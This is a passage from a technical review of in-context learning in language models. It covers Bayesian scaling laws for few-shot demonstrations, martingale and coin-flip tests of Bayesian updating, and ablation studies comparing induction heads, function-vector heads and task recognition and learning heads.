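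$$w_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^n}{\rho^+ (P^+)^n + \rho^- (P^-)^n}$$

The model's probability for the right answer to the next query is the weighted average $w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-$, or

$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{n+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{n+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{n} + \rho^- (P^-)^{n}}$$

Suppose that $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$ and the right task has a prior of 0.01.

| Demonstrations | Weight on the right task | Probability of the right answer |
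|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

The odds on the right task start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration triples them. The first two demonstrations raise the probability of the correct answer by only 0.04, because the right task still has little weight. The third and fourth together raise it by 0.22. A simple power law can't produce this slow start, because under it the earliest demonstrations always help most.

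Overcoming a low prior also takes fairly few extra demonstrations. If the prior were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the curve would have almost the same shape but would be shifted about two demonstrations later, because two triplings give a factor of nine, which nearly offsets the tenfold lower prior.

The formula treats each demonstration as one unit of evidence, but a model reads a demonstration token by token, and some demonstrations are more informative than others. The researchers therefore replace $n$ in the exponents with $\kappa n$, where $\kappa$ is an efficiency coefficient estimated from the data. The table uses $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the model would need eight demonstrations instead of four to reach 0.57.

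The derivation also assumes that all demonstrations are identical. Real ones differ, and some favor the wrong task. Suppose the answers are "Yes" or "No", and the right task gives "Yes" 90% of the time and the wrong task 30%. A demonstration with "Yes" triples the odds on the right task, but one with "No" divides them by seven. After four demonstrations from the right task, the probability of "Yes" averages 0.48 across prompts, not the 0.57 implied by identical demonstrations. A lower $\kappa$ can make up some of the difference, but it can't reproduce the variation between prompts, which makes an average curve more gradual than the formula implies.

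### How well the law fits

The researchers compared this law with the simple and bounded power laws, and with a logistic curve that differs from the bounded power law only in where the exponent applies:

$$L(n) = \frac{C}{1 + (n/n_c)^{a}} + K$$

They first trained small transformers on their own version of GINC, again with five processes. Models with one or two layers did not learn from demonstrations, so the averages cover five models with 3 to 16 layers. With five tasks, the full Bayesian law would need a separate number for the probability of each task's examples under every other task. To avoid this, the researchers gave each task one probability for its own examples and one for all others. The law then has 16 adjustable numbers for the five curves, compared with 15 for the simple power law and 20 for the other two.

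All four laws did about equally well when the researchers fitted them to complete curves. A harder test is to fit only the beginning of a curve and predict the rest. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities, as a fraction of the average observed probability. An error of 0.05 means predictions are typically off by 5% of that average. The last column covers seven existing language models, for which the researchers fitted the whole curve.

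| Law | First 5% of curve | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.163 |
| Simple power law | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian law was clearly best at predicting from the first 5% of a curve. With the first 10%, the simple power law was slightly ahead, and with more data the differences almost disappeared. The full Bayesian law, with all its separate probabilities, had an error of 0.182 in the 5% test, higher than that of any law in the table. So the good predictions from short curves depend on the simplified parameters as well as on Bayes' rule.

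The existing models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The researchers gave them as many demonstrations as would fit in their context windows, from six datasets that included true-or-false questions, logic problems and personality tests. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve fitted significantly better than the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law's small lead over the simple power law comes entirely from one model on one dataset, so it is little evidence that the Bayesian law is better.

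One advantage of the Bayesian law is that its parameters have meanings that researchers can sometimes check. On the synthetic data, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five tasks, as expected, because the training text used the five processes equally. The efficiency coefficient was mostly higher for longer demonstrations, which contain more evidence. In existing models, instruction tuning appeared to lower a task's prior more than it lowered the model's knowledge of the task.

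The researchers conclude that these models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. They do not claim to have proved the interpretation, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### Why the shape of the curve settles so little

In the two-task example, the Bayesian law and the power law look easy to distinguish. The error that remains after $n$ demonstrations is

$$P^+ - p_n = \frac{P^+ - P^-}{1 + \dfrac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\dfrac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\kappa n}}$$

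Once the right task has most of the weight, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the error falls exponentially. In the example, each further demonstration cuts the error to about a third of its previous value, so it is 0.07 after six demonstrations, 0.009 after eight and 0.001 after ten. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each cut of that size would take nearly ten times as many demonstrations.

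But researchers normally average over many tasks, which can turn exponential declines into a power law, as with Hutter's rare items. The rates of decline differ here because some tasks are much harder to identify than others. For example, "France → Paris" fits both naming the capital and naming the largest city, while "Australia → Canberra" fits only the first. If most demonstrations are like the French one, the error falls slowly, even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

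Suppose that the error for each task is proportional to $e^{-rn}$, with a different rate $r$ for each. Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that are always positive:

$$f(r) = \frac{n_c^{\,a}}{\Gamma(a)}\, r^{a-1} e^{-n_c r}$$

where $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The average error is then proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rn} f(r)\, dr = \frac{n_c^{\,a}}{\Gamma(a)} \int_0^\infty r^{a-1} e^{-(n_c + n) r}\, dr = \left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-a}$$

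This is exactly the bounded power law, with an exponent that depends only on how the rates vary between tasks.

If $a = 0.5$ and $n_c = 4$, the average rate is 0.125. If every task had that rate, the error would fall to 22% of its initial value after 12 demonstrations and to less than 0.1% after 60. With gamma-distributed rates, it falls only to 50% after 12 and 25% after 60. If no task had a rate below some minimum, the average error would eventually fall exponentially too, but this might become visible only in prompts far longer than anyone has tested.

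Bayesian inference can also produce a power law on a single task, if the task has adjustable parameters, such as the bias of a coin or the weights in a regression problem. The excess loss then falls as $1/n$, as it does for other learners with a fixed number of parameters, and its size depends on how many parameters there are. Let $\theta$ stand for $d$ such parameters, with true values $\theta^*$. A single demonstration carries a certain amount of information about them, which statisticians describe with a matrix $I$, the Fisher information. After many demonstrations, the learner's estimate $\hat\theta$ has errors with covariance of about $I^{-1}/n$. Near the true values, the extra loss that comes from using $\hat\theta$ is approximately

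$$\frac{1}{2} (\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top I\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

and its average is

$$\frac{1}{2} \operatorname{tr}\left( I \cdot \frac{I^{-1}}{n} \right) = \frac{d}{2n}$$

With 10 unknown parameters, the excess loss is about 0.05 after 100 demonstrations and 0.025 after 200. The result holds only if the prior doesn't rule out the true values and there are enough demonstrations for the approximations to be accurate.

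A power law in the number of demonstrations is therefore not evidence against Bayesian inference. An exponential decline isn't good evidence for it either, because other learners also produce one, including Hutter's memoriser when all items are equally common. Plotting each task separately only partly helps, because some sets of demonstrations for the same task are more informative than others, so averaging over prompts causes a milder version of the same problem.

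### Testing for Bayesian behaviour directly

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing for properties that a Bayesian learner must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian learner's predictions have the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

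for every $k$. In words, having seen $n$ flips, the learner must give heads the same probability on the next flip as on any later one.

This has a consequence that researchers can test. If a model generates some further flips itself and adds them to its prompt, its prediction may change in any single run, but the average over many runs must stay the same. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin. For example, a Bayesian learner that starts out considering every bias equally likely, and then sees three heads in four flips, gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it imagines that the next flip is heads, this rises to 5/7. If it imagines tails, it falls to 4/7. Since it imagines heads two-thirds of the time, the average is

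$$\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a series many times and checked whether the average outcome drifted along the continuations, and whether later outcomes depended on earlier ones in the way the martingale property requires. To allow for chance, they compared the results with the range that a real Bayesian learner produces under the same procedure.

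The simplest data were random sequences of two outcomes. After 50 observations, the models mostly stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three probabilities tested. Violations were more common when they generated 100 more. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the main test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property after 100 observations, and GPT-3.5 deviated from Bayesian predictions in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short texts about imaginary patients, in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 30% to 70%.

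Falck and colleagues also tested the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias, which for a Bayesian learner should shrink at a known rate as it sees more flips. They estimated each model's uncertainty from how much the share of heads varied between its continuations. This uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few observations. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

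Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is convincing as a claim about exact inference, but the violations in long continuations are weaker evidence than they seem. As they point out, small errors accumulate when a model's output is repeatedly fed back to it as input. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the model is given real demonstrations and makes a single prediction, so errors don't accumulate in this way.

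The test also assumes that a Bayesian learner would ignore the order of the data. But order nearly always matters in text, so a model trained on text would benefit from using it. In the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, the next token depends on a hidden state that changes over time. Exact Bayesian inference about those processes would depend on order and could also violate the martingale property. The test therefore rules out only a Bayesian learner that treats the observations as interchangeable.

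Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion from a different experiment with coins. They gave open models real sequences of flips and compared the probability of heads on the next flip with the Bayesian answer. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the learner has seen $k$ heads in $n$ flips, this answer is

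$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

The prior thus works like $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails that the learner has seen in advance.

Without any flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. Demonstrations worked better. Three flips brought the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the true bias, although some error remained even after 100. Larger models did not do better, and in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion weights), the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

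To see how the models update, Gupta and colleagues changed the coin halfway through. Heads had a probability of 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. A standard Bayesian learner counts all flips equally, so it adapts slowly to the change. The models adapted faster. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks the old counts each time a new flip arrives:

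$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma \alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma \beta + [\text{tails}]$$

where a bracket is 1 if the flip had that result and 0 if not. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the standard learner. The values that fitted best were well below 1 for most models.

| Model | Best-fitting discount factor | Largest possible total count |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
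| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The last column follows from the update rule. With a constant discount, $\alpha + \beta$ approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the prompt gets longer, so Llama 3.1 8B behaves as though it never had more than about eight flips' worth of evidence. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the most recent flip makes up 69% of the total.

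Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors. That seems fair for the models at the top of the table but generous for those at the bottom. Discounting can be rational, because someone who suspects that the coin may change should give recent flips more weight, and in this experiment it did change. But a learner with a constant discount stops improving after a few dozen flips at most, so its learning curve would flatten. This conflicts with Bertsch and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, who found gains from hundreds of demonstrations. The discount may therefore be specific to short sequences of flips, or much weaker in other models and tasks.

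Constant discounting also helps explain why models could pass the simpler test by Falck and colleagues. Take a learner with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives heads a probability of 2/3. An imagined head raises this to 0.8 and an imagined tail lowers it to 0.4, so the average, weighted by the learner's probabilities for heads and tails, is still 2/3. The learner has the martingale property even though it forgets half of its evidence at each step. Passing the simpler test is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs all its demonstrations equally, and the test of how fast uncertainty shrinks is better suited to detecting forgetting.

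These experiments put the whole sequence into one prompt. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a version in which the flips arrive one at a time over the turns of a conversation, which is closer to how people give evidence to a chatbot.

Gupta and colleagues also examined whether attention controls the updating. In Llama 3.1 8B, the amount of attention the model gave to a group of flips was almost uncorrelated with how close its estimate was to the Bayesian one. This is a limited test of the mechanism, because the amount of attention doesn't determine what the heads write into the residual stream. If a model keeps something like a posterior over tasks, the task vector at the last token is a more promising place to look for it.

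## Which attention heads few-shot learning depends on

Crosbie and Shutova lowered few-shot accuracy by removing heads that match and copy. Todd and colleagues made models perform tasks by adding the average outputs of heads that only partly fit that description. These results are compatible, but they don't show which heads a model relies on when given real demonstrations. To find out, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head from the same 12 models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion weights. Seven are from the Pythia family, four are versions of GPT-2, and one is Llama 2 7B.

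### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score, measured on repeated random tokens, and a function vector (FV) score, which is the head's average indirect effect under Todd and colleagues' procedure. They call the top 2% of heads by induction score "induction heads" and the top 2% by FV score "FV heads". Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each group has about 20.

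In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Induction heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and FV heads were slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct.

Overlap is a crude measure in small models, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head. In a model with 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5% means one shared head and 15% means three. These overlaps are small, but they are above the 2% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

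FV scores and induction scores are related. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were about as high for FV score. A typical FV head is therefore much better at matching than most heads, though not among the best in the model.

### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. Suppose a researcher removes the 102 heads with the highest induction scores (the top 10%) from a model with 1,024 heads. These will probably include many of the model's 20 FV heads, which tend to rank in the top 5–10% for induction. If accuracy falls, the researcher can't tell whether the model has lost its ability to copy or its information about the task.

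In their first experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads strictly in order of score, even if a head ranked high on both scores. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar, possibly because the two sets overlapped more.

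They then repeated the experiment with "exclusion". For induction heads, they removed the $n$ heads with the highest induction scores that were not in the top 2% for FV score. For FV heads, they removed the $n$ heads with the highest FV scores that were not in the top 2% for induction score. Heads in the top 2% for both scores were never removed. They computed FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they did not choose heads for their effect on the test tasks.

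With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion weights lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. The main findings held when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output instead of averages. The published version concludes that FV heads are the main drivers of few-shot learning, particularly in larger models.

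This is good evidence that a model can do these tasks without its specialised copying heads as long as its main FV heads are intact. The comparison favours FV heads somewhat, because the FV score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, much as the later test does, whereas the induction score comes from random tokens. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

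It is also unexplained why larger models depend more on FV heads. Higher FV scores alone do not seem to be the reason, because scores did not rise steadily with model size. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads write unusually long vectors for models of that size, and low in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B.

### Why the token-loss difference gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how removing heads changed the token-loss difference on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. By this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind did little more harm than removing random heads.

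*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeats the exclusion experiment in three newly trained models and helps explain this reversal. The first is an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion weights. The second, the grown model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The third, the looped model, runs one block of eight layers twice, so it has fewer weights. In all three, removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the opposite was true for the token-loss difference.

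The researchers also measured the damage at each position in a passage after removing 9% of heads. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing FV heads stayed roughly constant, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This matters because the token-loss difference is a subtraction. If removing some heads raises the loss by $a$ at the 50th token and by $b$ at the 500th, the new difference is

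$$(L_{50} + a) - (L_{500} + b) = (L_{50} - L_{500}) + (a - b)$$

Suppose the difference starts at 0.4. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, the difference stays at 0.4, even though the model has become worse at both positions. It falls to 0.3 if $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.15, although the total damage is smaller. The token-loss difference can therefore miss most of the harm from losing FV heads. In the ordinary 3-billion-weight model, FV heads were also more important than induction heads for predicting late tokens.

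The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting late tokens. In these two models, removing induction heads eventually hurt late-token prediction more than removing FV heads did. How much a model relies on each kind of head therefore depends on how it gets its depth as well as on its size.

### How this fits with earlier evidence for induction heads

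Yin and Steinhardt think they reached a different conclusion from Olsson and colleagues mainly because the latter used a different measure, the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues also ran ablations only on small models, where the two kinds of head differ less in importance.

Neither reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova's result, because they measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the result to the correlation between induction and FV scores, since Crosbie and Shutova removed the top induction heads, including any that were also FV heads. This explanation is plausible, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test it on those two models or on the letter-pattern tasks where the effect was largest.

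Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with blocked attention doesn't settle the question either. At the end of a few-shot prompt, it mainly blocks attention to the demonstrated answers, which the FV heads in GPT-J also attend to. Blocking this attention could therefore prevent a head from copying an answer or from gathering information about the task.

The two studies also used different tasks. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, a model could get the right answer by copying a label from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's main result is an average over 19 tasks, so induction heads could matter for some of them without affecting the average much.

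### How the two kinds of head develop

The makers of the Pythia models saved copies during training, and Yin and Steinhardt examined eight copies of each of the seven models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at about step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving for the rest of training.

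Many of the final FV heads started out with induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads. During training, their induction scores fell and their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no final induction head that had once had a high FV score.

No FV head was seen turning into an induction head, but there was little opportunity for this because induction scores had already levelled off when FV scores began to rise. FV heads may also appear late partly because of the rest of the network. The FV score measures a rise in the probability of the right answer, and a model that hasn't yet learned that "small" is the opposite of "big" can't show much of a rise, whatever information its heads provide.

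Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about this history. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, a model first learns to match and copy, which already helps with some tasks, and some of the heads involved later switch to conveying the task because that works better. This fits the order in which the two kinds of heads appear, the switch seen in individual heads, and the finding that the remaining induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head doesn't have to pass through an induction stage. Induction heads might still need to exist somewhere in the network before any FV heads can form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

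Yin and Steinhardt also conjecture that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The heads would still be matching, but their induction scores would fall because their attention also serves other purposes. Yin and Steinhardt see a serious problem with this idea, because removing FV heads without high induction scores still does a lot of harm. However, the experiment protects only the top 2% of heads by induction score from removal. A head at the 93rd percentile can still be removed, even though it is much better at matching than most. The results are therefore compatible with FV heads using some form of matching.

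Other research makes a combination more plausible. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is too large by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". It found heads that, at the equals sign of a new sum, write the instruction to add one. These heads are part of a circuit that resembles the induction circuit, except that it carries over a function instead of a token. Each head supplies a different part of the function. The paper also found similar mechanisms in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

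*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between the heads that produce function vectors and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA whatever words fill it. In the paper's test of this connection in Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy on the ABA pattern from 1% to 86%. When the researchers also disabled seven symbolic induction heads, accuracy fell to 65% on ABA but stayed at 89% on the ABB pattern. The vector therefore replaced the output of these heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. The researchers had multiplied the vector by 25, so the test shows what a strong signal can do, which may differ from what happens in a normal run. Still, matching a pattern and conveying a function are not clearly separate for tasks of this kind.

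### Heads that identify the possible answers and heads that choose one

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide few-shot learning differently, into task recognition and task learning. If the demonstrations label film reviews "positive" or "negative", task recognition is identifying those two words as the possible answers, and task learning is choosing the correct one for a given review. Earlier research had separated these abilities by changing the prompts, and Yang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for each.

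At the end of the network, the model scores every token by comparing the residual stream with a vector for that token. Let $u_y$ be the vector for label $y$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that the label vectors span. In other words, $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that is a combination of the label vectors. If $a_j$ is what head $j$ writes at the last position and $y^*$ is the right label, the scores are

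$$R_j = \lVert P a_j \rVert, \qquad T_j = \frac{1}{R_j}\;\underset{y' \neq y^*}{\mathrm{mean}}\; a_j \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})$$

The recognition score, $R_j$, measures how much output the head writes in the directions of the labels as a group. The learning score, $T_j$, measures how strongly that output favours the right label over the wrong ones.

For example, suppose the stream has three numbers, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the right label is "positive". A head that writes (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of zero, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (0.5, −0.5, 2) has a recognition score of only 0.7, but its learning score is 1.4. Because the learning score is a ratio, a head can rank high on it even if it writes very little along the label vectors.

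Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads by each score from six models with 3 to 34 billion weights, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations from one of seven classification datasets. The researchers measured accuracy and how often the model's answer was any of the labels in the prompt. The table gives the average results for Llama 3 8B.

| Demonstrations | Recognition heads removed | Learning heads removed |
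|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Answers that are valid labels fall from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls by about 30%, valid labels by about 10% |
| Letters in each text scrambled | Severe harm | Almost no effect |
| Labels replaced with arbitrary symbols such as "0" and "1" | Little effect | About the same harm as with unchanged demonstrations |

Without the learning heads, the model still usually gave one of the labels but was much worse at choosing the right one. Removing these heads had little effect when the texts were scrambled and gave no basis for choosing. This is strong evidence that the two groups of heads have different roles in classification.

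The last row suggests that recognition heads are less general than their name implies. If they picked up whatever labels a prompt uses, they should also matter for "0" and "1". They seem to promote words that the model already associates with the task, and other heads may handle arbitrary symbols. But recognition heads overlap considerably between tasks. Yang and colleagues combined two tasks in prompts such as "France, big → Paris, small" and found separate sets of heads for the capitals and the antonyms. Removing one task's recognition heads harmed performance on the other task, while removing its learning heads had little effect on the other task.

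The learning heads were in earlier layers than the recognition heads, which seems backwards. Yang and colleagues explain that the model starts to favour the right label over the wrong ones after only a few layers, but unrelated words still score higher than any label until much later layers.

They also added the heads' average outputs to prompts without demonstrations, as is done with function vectors. On classification tasks, outputs from recognition heads raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with demonstrations in most models, while outputs from learning heads helped less. In the two Qwen models, both worked about equally well. For writing positive or negative film reviews, the learning heads' outputs usually gave better results, although in Yi-34B adding outputs lowered the reviews' ratings.

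The classification test may underrate learning heads because it averages their outputs. In the example above, the learning head writes (0.5, −0.5, 2) when the right label is "positive". If it writes (−0.5, 0.5, 2) when the right label is "negative", its average over an equal number of each is (0, 0, 2), which favours neither label. The FV score also uses an average output, so it tends to miss heads that determine the answer to a particular query. Such heads may be neither FV heads nor induction heads. If so, comparing only those two kinds leaves out part of how the model reaches its answer.

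Yang and colleagues report that induction heads overlap strongly with recognition heads and that removing either has similar effects. They conclude that induction heads mainly help a model recognise the possible labels. But they identify induction heads by how strongly a head attends to the demonstrated labels from the end of a task prompt, not by the test with random tokens. Many FV heads would probably count as induction heads under this definition, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that specialised copying heads matter little for few-shot accuracy. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads, but that study found a correlation between the scores and little overlap.

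Recognition heads also may not be the same as FV heads. The recognition score measures only a head's direct contribution towards the labels. A function vector works mainly through its effect on later layers, so a head could contribute a lot to one and still have a low recognition score.

### What removing heads cannot show

If removing the specialised induction heads hurts performance no more than removing random heads, the model doesn't need them. It may still use them when they are present, because backup heads can take over once they are removed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed up to ten induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B and reports that the model could compensate for losing some of them on tasks that depend on meaning. Exclusion makes such compensation more likely because it leaves in place the FV heads that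 are best at matching.

Removing a whole group of heads can also hide opposing effects within it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the demonstrated labels in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to label pairs of numbers "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum is greater than 7. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, worked against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the six combinations of model and task.

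In the smallest model, on one task, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged, so removing all these heads at once could make it look as if none of them mattered. The model was right only 54.6% of the time on this task, where guessing gives 50%, so cancellers may be less important in models that do the task well. Their role also depends on the task. One group of heads worked against the right label on one number task but supported the right answer on antonyms.

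Wang chose heads by their direct effect on the answer, not their FV score, so these results don't show that Yin and Steinhardt's FV heads include many cancellers. But they imply that when removing a group of heads has a small effect, as with the induction heads in larger models, some heads in the group may still be active.

The evidence from large models is also limited, since no model in the two exclusion studies has more than 7 billion weights. The largest, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023. The 2026 models with 3 billion weights are newer, but the researchers trained them for their experiments. Crosbie and Shutova tested a model with 20 billion weights but did not use exclusion, and Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion but defined the heads differently. The growing importance of FV heads is therefore a trend among fairly small models and may not continue in much larger ones.

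## Whether a function vector represents the task itself

The claim that a function vector represents a task can mean several things. The weakest version is that adding the vector causes the model to do the task. A stronger version is that a task has the same vector however the prompt presents it. Another is that one vector is enough for any task the model can learn from demonstrations. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues gave good evidence for the first version on many simple tasks. They left the other two mostly open because they took their vectors from open-ended prompts and tested mainly one-step tasks with short answers.

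### The same concept in different formats

Opielka and colleagues compared vectors from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English. An open-ended antonym prompt lists pairs such as "goofy" and "serious" and ends with a word whose opposite the model must give. A multiple-choice prompt offers four options for each word, and the model answers with a letter. They wrote 50 prompts per format for each of seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

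They ranked the attention heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged over all the formats. For each prompt, they summed the outputs of the top few heads at the last token. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In the larger Llama, the vectors clustered by question type, not by concept. Vectors within a type had an average similarity of 0.90, even though each cluster contained all seven concepts. For a single concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles.

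The vectors clustered by format even when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself, so the difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word doesn't fully explain the clustering. In a separate analysis of three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, the outputs on multiple-choice prompts clustered by concept but were still nearly at right angles to the outputs on open-ended prompts.

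The vector as a whole is therefore not the same in both formats. Whether the vectors share a smaller part is less certain. Suppose that each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a format part $m_f$ and a concept part $s_c$, all at right angles to one another. A similarity of 0.90 between different concepts in one format means that $\lVert m_f \rVert^2 = 0.9$, which leaves 0.1 for the concept. If the concept part were identical in two formats $f$ and $g$, the similarity for one concept would be

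$$(m_f + s_c) \cdot (m_g + s_c) = \lVert s_c \rVert^2 = 0.1$$

Two function vectors from different prompt formats would look nearly unrelated if the concept part they share is small, even if that part is identical in both. Opielka and colleagues argue that a shared concept should show up as cosine similarity, but this measure can easily miss such a small part. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would be a better test.

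### Concept vectors

Opielka and colleagues then looked for heads that do respond to the concept in the same way in every format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that examines how similar a component's responses to different inputs are to one another. For head $j$, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They made a second list that has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

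$$\text{score}_j = \rho\left( \cos(a_j(p), a_j(q)),\; [c(p) = c(q)] \right)$$

where $a_j(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$, $c(p)$ is the prompt's concept, and the correlation runs over all pairs $p, q$.

For example, four prompts could cover antonyms and plurals, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. They form six pairs, two of which share a concept. If a head's outputs are most similar for those two pairs, its score is 0.83, the highest possible when no two pairs are equally similar. If its outputs are most similar for the two pairs that share a format, and next most similar for the two that share a concept, its score is zero.

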